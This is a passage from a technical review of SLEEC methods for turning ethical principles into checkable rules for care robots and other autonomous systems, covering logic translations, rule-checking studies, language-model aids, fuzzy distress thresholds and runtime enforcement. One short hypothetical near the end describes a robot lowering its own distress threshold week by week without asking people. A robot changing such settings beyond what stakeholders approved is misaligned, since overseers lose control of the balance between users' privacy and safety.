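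For the curtain rule, let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that they are dressed and *h* that they are highly distressed. Let *o* be a duty to open the curtains, *n* a duty not to open them and *s* a duty to explain. The rule becomes:

(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

The robot can use this formula while running. If its sensors establish *a* and *d*, it derives *o* and plans how to open the curtains. Troquard and colleagues also write the rule in Prolog and Answer Set Programming, two logic programming languages that some robot software already supports. They prove that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of rules is *coNP-complete*, which means that no known method is fast for every large set, but a few dozen rules are unlikely to cause difficulty in practice.

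The translation is simple enough for an engineer to use directly, but it needs care in three places.

Troquard and colleagues place each exception inside the one before it, whereas in the SLEEC language the last exception overrides all the others. This changes the result of one of the firefighting drone's rules. When its battery is critical, the drone must sound an alarm, unless it detects a person, in which case it flies home, unless the temperature is above 35°C. If it is 40°C and nobody is there, the rule lapses in the SLEEC language, but under Troquard and colleagues' translation the drone must sound the alarm. (They mention the other reading as a possible alternative.)

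They also say that checking a set of rules for consistency is easy. But the duty to open the curtains and the duty not to are separate symbols, *o* and *n*, so a robot can have both without contradiction in this logic. The engineer has to add ¬(*o* ∧ *n*) before a solver can detect the conflict.

Their logic programs treat any missing fact as false. If the robot has no reading for whether the user is dressed, it treats them as undressed, which is cautious. But it also treats them as calm when it has no reading for distress, which could leave a distressed user with the curtains shut.

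### Nine rule sets

Feng and colleagues presented the largest test of these tools at the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for nine systems. The systems included ALMI and the dressing robot, as well as a factory robot, a hospital triage system, a monitor for drivers' attention and a program that checks data-processing agreements. Three were at the design stage and five were prototypes. The study lists the ninth, ALMI, as deployed, although Calinescu and colleagues describe it as a prototype.

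For each system, between two and five of the writers drew up the rules and reviewed them by hand. They then met the tool's developers to run LEGOS-SLEEC, which took less than a minute per system. The writers decided which of the reported faults were genuine:

| Fault | Genuine | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |
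| Over-restriction | 2 | 0 |

These figures add up to 68 genuine faults, but the paper's abstract gives 62 and its table of repairs covers 63. The 62 may come from subtracting the six false alarms from 68, although the 68 already excludes them. A later paper on the tool gives only 40 for the same number of rules. The total is uncertain, but even the lowest figure is about one fault for every six rules, in rules that people had already reviewed.

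The 20 situational conflicts are the best evidence that the tool is useful. Each involved two or three rules and arose only in a narrow set of circumstances, so people could easily overlook it. Eight were in the rules for monitoring drivers, which were also so strict that the system could not achieve two of its main purposes.

More than half of the faults were insufficiencies, and this number depends partly on how many concerns people wrote down. All six false alarms were also insufficiencies, because some concerns were too general. Deciding whether a fault was genuine could take a long discussion. In one case, the writers had to settle whether it was bad to let patients disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. The tool could show that the rules allowed this, but someone who values autonomy might want the rules to allow it.

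The writers added a rule in 60% of repairs, refined one in 23%, and deleted or merged rules in the rest. The self-driving car started with 19 rules and gained 20 more as the writers fixed 11 faults. New rules can conflict with old ones, as the curtain example shows, so a team should run the check again after each round of repairs. Feng and colleagues do not report whether the repaired sets passed a second check. The writers judged one fault in the driver-monitoring rules too complex to fix.

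Feng and colleagues acknowledge several threats to the validity of their results:

- The people who wrote the rules were co-authors of the paper, although they had no part in developing the tool.
- There were only nine systems. The researchers chose them from different fields and stages of development, and spent about 140 hours on them.
- Many of the systems had already been through earlier rounds of correction, and the writers reviewed their rules by hand first, so the tool had fewer faults left to find. The writers thought that skipping the manual review would have saved them at least ten hours.
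- The favourable comments on the tool came from the same writers, who may have been biased. The researchers leave a controlled study to future work.

The study also has no independent list of the faults in each set, so it cannot show how many the tool missed. The researchers could have estimated this by planting some faults and counting how many of them the tool found.

### Can people use the tools?

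In a preliminary trial of SLEECVAL, eight people, including lawyers, philosophers and roboticists, wrote rules for their own projects. They found the language intuitive but wanted clearer explanations than the raw output of FDR4. Users of the first version of LEGOS-SLEEC had similar complaints. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report in *LEGOS-SLEEC* that the tool did not point out typing errors or undefined events, so people had to guess why it had rejected a rule. Its reports also listed every measure at every moment, even though only a few were relevant.

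Kolyakov and colleagues redesigned the tool and tested it with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each used the old version on half the problems and the new version on the rest. All four were faster with the new version. Their average time to understand and resolve a conflict fell from about 3.7 to 2.1 (presumably minutes), and their average time for an insufficiency fell from about 5.0 to 2.4.

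Four people are too few for a reliable estimate, and they used the two versions on different problems. Kolyakov and colleagues also credit some of the improvement to autocomplete, which makes rules quicker to write but no easier to understand. More importantly, they measured speed but not the quality of the repairs, so someone who took a few seconds to cut ALMI's ban to one minute would have scored very well. Researchers have since tried using language models to explain the faults.

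### After a rule set passes

A rule set can pass every check and still be bad. A single rule telling the robot to open the curtains whenever anyone asks has no conflicts and no redundancy. It fails the insufficiency test only if somebody has listed the exposure of an undressed user as a concern. The check is only as thorough as the list of concerns. If neither the rules nor the concerns account for a window cleaner outside, for example, the software cannot detect a problem involving one. The people who write the list may have the same blind spots as those who wrote the rules, especially if they are the same people. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that what is obviously reasonable to a person in a given situation is very hard to write down as requirements.

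Even if the rules are sound, the robot may fail to follow them. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines verification as establishing that a system conforms to its specified requirements, and SLEEC-TK can verify a model of the robot's behaviour written in RoboChart, a diagram language. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, engineers have designed ALMI to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The software finds a trace in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help five minutes later, one minute more than the fall rule allows. The engineers then have to change the design. The model only describes how the robot responds after it detects a fall, so even if the model passes, the team still has to test whether the robot's camera can recognise a person lying behind the sofa.

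A team can reduce the risk of harmful repairs by sending each one back to the third stage of the 2022 method, the search for SLEEC concerns. For ALMI's shorter ban, stakeholders would need to consider what the robot may do two minutes after a fall if there is no fire and the user still refuses help.

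## Language models as aids to elicitation

Suppose that when a robot's battery is low, one rule requires it to mute its notifications and another requires it to send the user a warning. Most people would see that the rules conflict, but a checker such as LEGOS-SLEEC would not detect this, because it treats *MuteNotifications* and *SendUserWarning* as unrelated labels. Researchers first brought language models into the SLEEC process to supply this kind of common sense, and have since used them to explain faults and suggest repairs. In related work, models also draft requirements and play the role of stakeholders.

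### Relations between capabilities

Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give the battery example and describe a pipeline called RAINCOAT. They illustrate it with DAISY, a robot that helps assess patients arriving at a hospital emergency department:

1. People follow the 2022 method to link principles to capabilities and write rules. For DAISY, autonomy leads to "when MeetingPatient then ExplainProtocols".
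2. A language model proposes relations of meaning between events and between measures, and people accept or reject each one. For DAISY, they accepted that *MeetingUser* and *MeetingPatient* are the same event, because patients are its only users.
3. LEGOS-SLEEC checks the rules together with the accepted relations. If meeting a user and examining their state can't happen at the same moment, nobody can build a robot that obeys "when MeetingUser then ExamineState", since a response without a time limit is due at once.
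4. People repair the rule, here by allowing ten minutes, and run the check again.

The model was GPT-4. Its prompt contained the grammar of the rule language, the names of the events and measures, and a definition and example of each relation, such as one event always happening before another. GPT-4 had to write a justification before each verdict, which seemed to make its answers more consistent. The researchers also asked for confidence scores, but found them artificial.

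A program then looks for contradictions among the proposed relations. If drinking water is a kind of drinking, and nobody can drink while speaking, then nobody can drink water while speaking. If the model has not proposed that last relation, the program sends it a follow-up question. This filter removes inconsistencies, but it does not catch a false relation that is consistent with the rest. For example, it could accept that every user of DAISY is a patient. An emergency nurse would probably notice sooner than a philosopher that a mother who answers DAISY's questions for her small child is arguably a user but not a patient.

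An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist reviewed the relations GPT-4 proposed for the nine rule sets used in the earlier test of LEGOS-SLEEC. They judged 53 of 103 correct by majority vote. The share ranged from 15 of 20 for DAISY to 1 of 9 for a system that monitors drivers' attention. GPT-4 proposed none for the dressing robot, although a system with 96 named events and measures probably has some. Adding the correct relations exposed 13 further faults, six of them vacuous conflicts and seven redundancies. Nine of the 13 were in DAISY's rules.

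So the method found faults that logic alone had missed, and the review took 4 to 30 minutes per system. However, Feng and colleagues did not count the relations that GPT-4 failed to propose, and the reviewers were co-authors, although they had not helped develop the method. Some of the faults may also be minor. In the DAISY example, nobody had meant the robot to examine a patient at the instant of meeting them, and the rule only lacked a time limit.

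In a second experiment, two pairs of people wrote rules for a lung-disease app and a robot for people with dementia. A lawyer and a doctor who followed the structured method without software wrote 57 rules for the robot, which contained 36 faults (34 according to the text). With the whole pipeline, the pairs wrote 26 rules for the robot and 28 for the app and resolved every fault, but took at least twice as long. The pairs and systems differed between conditions, so the experiment can't separate the language model's contribution from the checker's. People rejected 81 of the 145 relations that GPT-4 proposed in this experiment.

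These figures are out of date because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4. A current model would probably propose fewer false relations, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the study.

### From a counterexample to an explanation

In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) present the next SLEEC tool, SLEEC-LLM, which works with SLEECVAL and uses a language model after the check. In their example, one rule requires a care robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a fall, and another forbids the call for two minutes if the emergency level is low. The model checker reports this conflict as a trace: a fall, two readings of the emergency level and a row of tocks (time steps). To understand this trace, a lawyer would have to know that it stops because no more time can pass without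 a rule being broken.

SLEEC-LLM puts the trace into a prompt along with the rules, their translation into process algebra and a plain description of the robot. The language model then fills in a template. It names the two rules, describes a situation in which they conflict, classifies the error and gives a justification. It also suggests two repairs and gives a reason for each. A repair may add, combine, remove or modify rules.

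Two small groups of experts in fields such as law and ethics tested the tool on rule sets with deliberate faults. Each group had 25 minutes per task and used the tool for its first task only:

| System | Help from SLEEC-LLM | Resolved | Time | Rounds of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI care robot | Yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| ALMI care robot | No | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 6 |
| Forest drone | Yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
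| Forest drone | No | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 8 |

Kleijwegt and colleagues report 63% less time and 63% fewer rounds per repair with the tool. The total number of rounds fell only from 14 to 10, so most of the drop in rounds per repair comes from the larger number of repairs. Participants did the task without the tool second, so they may also have been tired by then. The paper doesn't give the number of participants or name the model. Participants liked the explanations and felt more confident, but some had trouble with incorrect syntax.

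The larger gap is that the study measured whether the conflicts disappeared, and not whether the repairs were any good. In the fall example, a team could delete the rule against calling, and the robot would then summon help for every stumble. It could instead turn that rule into an exception to the other one, which would spare people an unwanted call. Both repairs satisfy the checker. A person choosing between two suggestions may not think of a third, such as asking the user. (People can make hasty repairs unaided, as the shortened ban in ALMI's fall rule shows.)

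Some reports can be made readable without a language model. Kolyakov and colleagues shortened the reports on situational conflicts by showing only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules, which removed more than 80% of the values. Filtering in this way adds no false causes, but it also produces no suggested repairs, which they leave to future work. Calinescu and colleagues, in their 2026 account of the whole process, mention a language model only as support for debugging, while stakeholders still derive the rules.

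### Drafting the rules

No published study seems to have tested whether a model can draft SLEEC rules from principles, so the evidence comes from similar tasks. The closest in form is turning legal texts into rules with exceptions. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) gave several models the complaints section of an Australian telecommunications code and compared the output with 52 rules written by experts. OpenAI's o3 produced 57 rules, of which 36 fully matched an expert's rule. A version of GPT-4o trained on other parts of the code produced 45, of which 36 also fully matched.

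Under the code, a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. One draft listed these permissions but left out the ban on closing complaints, to which they are exceptions. Other drafts wrongly joined conditions with "and" instead of "or", or included conditions that had no basis in the text.

Some of the extra rules were justified by the code and missing from the experts' version, so not every mismatch was a mistake. Experts also disagree with one another. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced people separately encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning, rising to between 26% and 53% after they settled on a shared vocabulary. A model's rules may therefore differ from the experts' because they reflect another defensible reading, and someone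 still has to decide which reading to adopt.

Drafting from principles is harder to mark, since there is no text to compare the draft with. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems*, had four copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash exchange drafts and criticism. One played a requirements engineer and another an "ethics advocate". The systems were an app that translates Saudi Sign Language and a detector of fake reviews in Arabic. For each, the benchmark was the list of requirements from one interview of 30 to 40 minutes with a researcher who knew the subject:

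| System | Requirements from the interview | Covered by a single prompt | Covered by the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-language app | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Fake-review detector | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The agents and the single prompt each covered 14 of the 21 requirements, or two-thirds. The paper's conclusion gives 81% for the agents and 75% for the single prompt, which these counts do not support. The agents also produced 16 relevant requirements that were in neither the interviews nor the single-prompt drafts, while the single prompt contributed five of its own.

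Neither method produced the requirement that all participants in data collection for the sign-language app sign a consent form. The agents also omitted the requirement to tell users that the app sends their video to the cloud. A single-prompt draft included a requirement for training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, but this requirement did not reappear consistently when the researchers repeated the prompt. They analysed only one run per system, so another run might have scored quite differently.

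Another model split the drafts into separate requirements, and the first author corrected the result. The interviewees were researchers rather than people who use sign language, so the benchmark may lack what matters most to sign language users. In an earlier dataset by the same three authors, *Leveraging LLMs for User Stories in AI Systems* (2025), about a third of the model-written user stories were ambiguous. Depending on the model, between 15% and 33% of the stories touched on an ethical principle.

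The agents' drafts also contained exact figures, such as a 72-hour limit for answering appeals against a wrongly flagged review. A tester can check such a limit, but nobody had decided on it. The agents left other values blank for people to fill in, which is much better because a blank makes it obvious that somebody has to decide.

### Simulated stakeholders

Some systems use language models in place of the people a team would interview. In Jin, Sun and colleagues' *iReDev* (2025), models play an interviewer, an end user and a deployer, among other roles, and people can confirm or correct the results. The researchers tested it on ten software systems and report that it produced better requirements documents than earlier methods, as judged by standard metrics and another language model. These evaluations can show that a document is varied and well organised, but not that an actual user would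 have given the same answers.

Simulation has a clearer use in training. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education*, Binkhonain and Alharbi (2026) compared 69 students who interviewed either a simulated stakeholder or non-technical staff playing the part. Those with the simulation asked better questions and identified more of the features, although students found the human role-players more realistic and engaging. Since the staff were acting too, the study provides little evidence about whether a simulation could replace a real client.

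*The Personality Trap* (2026) finds that, in wider research on human participants, some studies report that models match human responses while others report systematic failures. The risk of such failures is probably greatest for people whom designers seldom meet. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) cites evidence that model-written personas can seem informative and consistent while relying on stereotypes.

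A model playing a user with dementia could discuss the curtain rule fluently, but it could not show the team whether the real user pulls away from the robot's gripper. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) simulates how neurodivergent people might use an interface. It sensibly offers the simulation as a way to inspect designers' assumptions and rejects using it as a substitute for participation.

### Does a draft replace judgement or prompt it?

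The SLEEC process is meant to obtain people's judgement about what a machine should do. A language model can produce 30 tidy rules in a minute, and a busy team may approve them because nothing looks wrong. Stakeholders would then have signed off on rules that reflect little of their own thinking, which weakens any claim to legitimacy. Yamani and colleagues themselves warn that companies could use such tools for *ethics-washing*, which means appearing to care about ethics without really engaging with it.

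Defenders can reply that a draft gives people something to dispute. A physiotherapist may have more to say about a specific rule than about "beneficence". De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) provide a good test case in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, although people wrote the rules. Their robot supervises exercise for patients with diabetes. If a patient does too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If the patient has a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse only after it has tried encouragement. (The robot's main program is supposed to handle severe problems.) So if a patient stopped because of a sore knee, the robot would first encourage them to keep going.

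It is easier to argue with a rule like that than with a principle. But the researchers had already refined their rules with outside experts, and the published version still lists the exceptions in that order. The experts may have had good reasons to accept that order. Either way, showing people a draft does not guarantee that they will object to its weak points.

Other evidence is also mixed. The reviewers rejected nearly half of GPT-4's relations, so people clearly can resist a model's suggestions. However, these reviewers were experts marking short statements right or wrong, and the statements were about rules they had written themselves. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), model-written revisions of stakeholders' own statements scored higher than the originals, including on alignment with what the stakeholders meant. The revisions may also have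 helped people understand their own requirements. In this study, though, the stakeholders made their judgements first and the model only reworded them.

*The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) cites studies in which people found model-written personas realistic and rated them about as highly as human-written ones. It also cites a warning that models rarely capture real users' deeper experiences. If both are true, a draft can be wrong without looking wrong. Better models could make errors harder to notice, because they will make fewer of the obvious mistakes that put a reader on guard.

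None of these studies compares a team that starts from a model's draft with one that starts from its own discussion. Such a comparison would be simple to run. Researchers could plant a few harmful but plausible rules in the draft, count how many the first team catches, and see which concerns only the second team raises. Until someone does this, stakeholders should write down their own concerns before they see a model's draft. They can then compare the draft with their own list and still learn what they missed.

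## Vague conditions, individual users and changing norms

The last exception in the curtain rule applies when the user is "highly distressed". A carer can apply this condition without defining it, but a robot needs a numerical threshold for distress.

### From a word to a threshold

To detect distress, the robot needs a sensor, such as a smart watch that reads the user's pulse. It also needs a formula that turns the readings into a score, say from 0 to 1, and a threshold above which the user counts as highly distressed.

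*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that a measure in the rule language can be true or false, a number, or a point on a scale. In its example, a user asks a system to stop monitoring their vital signs while the system rates their risk as high. One rule requires the system to notify a caregiver, and another forbids this because the user has asked for privacy and has not agreed to involve anyone else. If the designers had set a slightly higher threshold for "high" risk, the rules would not have conflicted and the system would not have had to notify the caregiver.

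No score separates distressed people from calm ones perfectly. Suppose the robot receives 1,000 requests to open the curtains from undressed users, who are highly distressed in 100 cases and not in the other 900. The error rates in this table are invented:

| Threshold | Distressed users missed | Other users counted as distressed | Cases of distress ignored | Curtains wrongly opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
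| 0.4 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 180 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 5% | 20 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 9 |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 prevents 135 exposures but leads the robot to ignore 15 more distressed people, or nine exposures prevented for each additional person ignored. Raising it again to 0.8 prevents only 1.2 exposures for each additional person ignored. A team that thinks ignoring a distressed person is as bad as five exposures should therefore choose 0.6, while a team that thinks it is as bad as ten should choose 0.4. Engineers can measure the error rates, but an engineer who picks 0.6 because it looks reasonable is also deciding, without asking anyone, the ethical question of how many exposures are as bad as ignoring one distressed person.

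The best threshold also depends on the user. If a user rarely gets upset, and is highly distressed in only 20 of the 1,000 requests, an agent with a threshold of 0.6 would open the curtains correctly 16 times and wrongly 49 times, so about three in four openings would be mistakes.

A better sensor would reduce both kinds of error but would not settle borderline cases, because two carers who know everything about a user's state may still disagree about whether "highly distressed" describes it.

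### Degrees of distress

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes handling such terms with *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true. A *membership function* gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which something belongs to a category. The paper's function for "young" assigns 1 to a 25-year-old, 0.5 to a 30-year-old and 0.1 to a 40-year-old.

They begin with "dressed", which is also vague. In their example, the user gives each kind of clothing a score: 0.4 for tops, 0.5 for bottoms, 0.8 for sleepwear and 1 for dresses. She also sets a threshold of 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so she is dressed, but trousers alone leave her undressed. Extra garments of the same kind add nothing, since nobody becomes more dressed by putting on more socks. (Their algorithm does this by skipping any score it has already counted. A user who gave tops and bottoms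 0.45 each would therefore be undressed while wearing both.)

Distress takes more steps. They follow *test-score semantics*, an approach from the fuzzy-logic pioneer Lotfi Zadeh, which tests each part of a vague phrase against data and combines the partial scores:

1. The robot takes the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, and works out how far each belongs to its categories. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate between 90 and 153 is medium, one above 180 is high, and one in between is partly both.
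2. It applies a table of rules, such as "if the user is old and all three readings are high, distress is high". A rule is only as true as its least true condition, so its weight *wᵢ* is the smallest of the four degrees.
3. Each rule points to low, medium or high distress, with a value *Dᵢ* of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The overall score is the weighted average D* = Σ*Dᵢwᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.
4. If the user is undressed, the robot opens the curtains only when D* is above 0.6.

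Suppose that age, blood pressure and temperature each belong fully to one category, and that the table maps a medium heart rate to medium distress and a high one to high distress. If membership shifts evenly from medium to high between 153 and 180, a heart rate of 171 is one-third medium and two-thirds high. D* is then 0.5 × ⅓ + 0.8 × ⅔ = 0.7, and the curtains open. At 162, D* is exactly 0.6 and the curtains stay shut.

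In Assadi and Inverardi's case study, an undressed user scores 0.635, so the robot opens the curtains. They do not report the readings or arithmetic behind this score, and they did not test the method on users.

### Where the choice went

For the user with the racing heart, the calculation reduces to whether their pulse is above 162. The intermediate steps treat truth as a matter of degree, but the robot must still reach a yes or no at the end, and someone has to choose the threshold for "yes".

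Fuzzy logic divides this choice into many smaller ones. Four readings with three categories each require a table of 81 entries, each a judgement about when a person is distressed. Assadi and Inverardi give one of these entries. They say they chose a cut-off of 0.6 because "high" outweighs "medium" above it. By their formula, however, the two have equal weight at 0.65 if no low-distress rule applies. With a cut-off of 0.65, the user in the case study would have kept their privacy.

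The choice of heart-rate ranges is also easy to miss. They appear to come from exercise advice, since 90 and 153 are 50% and 85% of 180, a common estimate of a 40-year-old's maximum. Someone sitting in a chair with a pulse of 140 may be terrified, but this system counts the reading as medium. Conversely, an old person with a bad infection could have a high reading on all three measures, and if they asked for daylight, the robot would open the curtains when it should be calling a doctor.

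Assadi and Inverardi's method treats a naked user the same as one who scores 0.79 for clothing, although they say it balances privacy against autonomy and health. A method that made fuller use of the scores could require more distress to outweigh privacy when the user was wearing less.

So the proposal mostly moves the vagueness into the membership functions and the table. That is still some progress, because people can inspect and dispute a number more easily than an engineer's unstated idea of distress. Letting users score their own clothes is a particularly good idea, since they know best what they mind the neighbours seeing. A team could also make the boundary less abrupt, for example by having the robot keep the curtains shut for scores below 0.5, open them above 0.7, and offer a dressing gown in between.

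### Enforcing and switching rules in use

Once the thresholds are set, the robot has to apply them while it works. De Sanctis and colleagues, whose exercise robot appeared earlier, built a separate program that watches the robot and steps in when a rule applies. It runs in a loop:

1. A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions. A room at 26°C or above, for example, counts as "too warm".
2. An enforcer checks the conditions against the rules and works out what the robot has to do.
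3. An executor translates this into tasks, which the robot performs ahead of whatever it had planned.

The rules have conditions that adapt the robot's behavior to the patient and the room. Before a training session, the robot normally greets the patient in their own language and begins. If the patient cares about privacy, it closes the door first. If the room is also too warm, it asks permission to leave the door open. If the patient refuses, it closes the door and alerts a nurse instead of starting the session.

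De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with random conditions. The program chose the expected action every time and added an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The rule engine's share of that delay grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but was only about 15 milliseconds for a rule set the size of the largest they found in earlier work. They also demonstrated one rule on a humanoid robot, although that prototype does not yet implement time limits.

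The expected actions came from the rules, so these tests show only that the program follows the rules, not that the rules are good. As in Troquard and colleagues' work, an exception applies only if all the earlier ones do, so the exercise rule's exception for physical problems doesn't cover a patient who finishes every repetition but hurts a knee. The robot shows that patient the next exercise a minute later, and a test would count this as a success. The four experts who reviewed the rules were all researchers who had published on SLEEC methods. A physiotherapist might have been more likely to notice this problem.

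Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, build the variation into the robot's own code. For the curtain rule, a programmer writes three versions of the response: open the curtains, refuse and explain why, or warn the user and then open them. Each exception has a *layer*, a piece of code the system can switch on or off. One component tracks the context, and another activates the layer for whichever exception applies. When the user makes a request, the robot runs the version in the active layer, or the default if no layer is active.

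The warning improves on the 2022 rule because it gives a distressed user a last chance to object. The paper is a three-page abstract presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, and it reports no tests.

The two designs differ in how easily a team can change the rules. In the design by Casadei and colleagues, each new exception needs new code. De Sanctis and colleagues keep the rules in a separate model, which a team can replace while the robot is running. They suggest this would allow different rules for different users, or let a user negotiate with the robot over what it should do, but they have tested neither idea.

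### Can a robot predict what its user would want?

Rules for each user would be easier to write if a person's values predicted how they wanted conflicts resolved. *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values* (Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 396 people and a family location-sharing app. In one scenario, a father wants to be notified when his eight-year-old daughter reaches the park, but he also wants no notifications between three and five, when he has a meeting. If she arrives at four, the app can't meet both requests.

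Each participant divided a pie chart among five values to show how much each mattered in general. They did the same for each request, to show which values it supported. The model then compares the distances. For each value, it calculates |request 2 − user| − |request 1 − user|, and a positive result favours request 1. The numbers below are from the authors' own example:

| | Friendship | Privacy | Safety | Independence | Responsibility |
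|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User in general | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Request 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Request 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Result | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

(The paper gives 0.2 for safety, which seems to be a slip.) Safety is this user's most important value and request 2 supports it far more, but the model counts safety in favour of request 1 because 0.2 is closer to 0.3 than 0.5 is. This is odd, because most people who cared about safety would probably want more of it.

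The participants, recruited online, played the part of a parent or a child and produced 1,067 conflicts. They preferred the later request in 65.5% of them. They also tended to prefer requests to do something over requests not to. Kayal and colleagues compared how well different information predicted these choices:

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Order of the requests | 68.4% |
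| Order and values | 75.1% |
| Order and type of request (do or don't) | 77.6% |
| Order, type and values | 77.9% |

Adding values to a model that already includes the order and type improves it by only 0.3 percentage points. The improvement is statistically significant but would hardly matter to a user. The researchers do not report testing the models on new data, and the later request was always on the right of the screen, which may have influenced participants. All the participants were adults, including those who played the children.

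Even the best model was wrong in more than a fifth of cases. That error rate is tolerable when a mistake means an unwanted notification, but not when it means exposing someone through a bedroom window. A care robot should also be careful about following the latest request. If a user has calmly said, "Never open the curtains while I'm undressed," and later asks in a panic for them to be opened, a robot that follows the most recent request will open them. Kayal and colleagues doubt that people will readily accept an app that settles their conflicts for them, however accurate it is. Asking the user is slower but lets them correct a misunderstanding before it does harm.

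### Conflicts that nobody foresaw

In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) argue that neither rule design nor training can remove every conflict in advance. They accept that designers can often find rules that contradict each other. But other conflicts arise only in particular situations, and there are too many of these to list. These conflicts occur because there is too little time, one action makes another impossible, or the agent doesn't know enough.

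A single rule can conflict with itself. In one example, a robot ship has to protect merchant vessels from pirates, who attack four vessels at once. Ranking the rules doesn't help because the same duty applies four times. A care home could face the same problem if a robot had to reach any fallen resident within a minute and two fell at the same time. A checker for SLEEC rules might fail to detect the conflict, because an event in the rule language doesn't record which resident it concerns, so one visit would satisfy the rule for both falls.

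Jones and colleagues want an agent in this position to recognise that the conflict is new, work out what kind it is, look for relevant information, compare possible actions, and monitor whether the chosen one works. They list seven kinds of knowledge it needs. Applied to the two falls, these might be:

| Knowledge | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules and ways of interpreting them | Going to a fallen resident is a duty, but the robot may have to compare harms if it can't do it twice |
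| Preferences that depend on the situation | Leaving someone it has started to help is worse than going to the other person first |
| Uses of its own abilities | It can speak to the second resident through the intercom |
| The current situation | One resident is not responding |
| Quality of information | One alarm may come from a watch that fell off a table |
| Type of conflict | Both demands come from the same rule |
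| Whether an option would help | Calling a nurse could resolve the conflict, but ranking the rules could not |

They support the list with naval simulations. In one, a ship low on fuel searches for a sailor who has fallen overboard. Under a strategy that weighed rescue against returning to port, the ship sometimes abandoned the sailor after spotting him. Under another, the ship gave up only if it had not yet spotted him, and this strategy did nearly as well overall. In the pirate simulation, the strategy that combined each ship's ransom value with the chance of saving it avoided the most ransom. This is unsurprising, since success was measured by ransom avoided and the crews' lives did not count separately. The researchers did not ask people what they would have wanted the ships to do.

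Someone could write a rule for each of these cases now that Jones and colleagues have described them, but they claim that nobody could do so for all cases beforehand, which is hard to deny. Still, if the agent may weigh a duty against other considerations, people have to decide when it may do so, and that decision is itself a rule. In *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles*, Rakow (2025) wants developers to anticipate conflicts between values before deployment. The two approaches are compatible, because developers can settle the conflicts they foresee and decide how much freedom the system has in the others.

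### What the robot may change by itself

A robot should be free to update its factual information, for example when it detects that the room has reached 26°C or learns that a user's resting pulse is unusually low because they take beta-blockers. It can also choose between exceptions that stakeholders have already approved. Users should be able to change settings that mainly affect themselves, such as what counts as dressed.

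Stakeholders should decide on new exceptions, changes in which principle comes first, and new uses of personal data. In an emergency that no rule covers, the robot may have to act before anyone can meet. It can then use the fallbacks meant for conflicts that people cannot resolve, and should record what it did so that the team can decide whether to make that response a rule.

Thresholds are the hardest to classify, because a change that looks technical can alter the balance between principles. A robot that lowered its distress threshold by 0.01 a week, perhaps because users complained less when the curtains opened, would get from 0.6 to 0.4 in 20 weeks. With the invented error rates, it would then wrongly open the curtains four times as often. Allowing changes in only one direction would not be safe either, since a robot with a higher threshold would ignore more distressed people. It would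 be better for stakeholders to set a range and have the robot ask before going outside it.

People's circumstances and the law also change, so a rule set needs a review date even if nobody complains. A user who could weigh up a request last year may no longer be able to. If the rules can be replaced while the robot is running, such updates are easy, but an administrator could also quickly change someone's care without telling them. A new rule set should go through the same checks as the first, and the user or their representative should hear about the change before it takes effect.

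## Other ways of deriving requirements from values

Engineers and philosophers have also developed four families of methods for turning values into something a machine can act on. These differ from SLEEC rules mainly in what people supply and when someone has to make an ethical judgement.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | Where people judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLEEC rules | Principles, capabilities and stakeholders' concerns | Rules with exceptions | In each conflict |
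| Value and goal modelling | Stakeholders' values and the system's purposes | Requirements linked to values | In ranking values or negotiating over conflicts |
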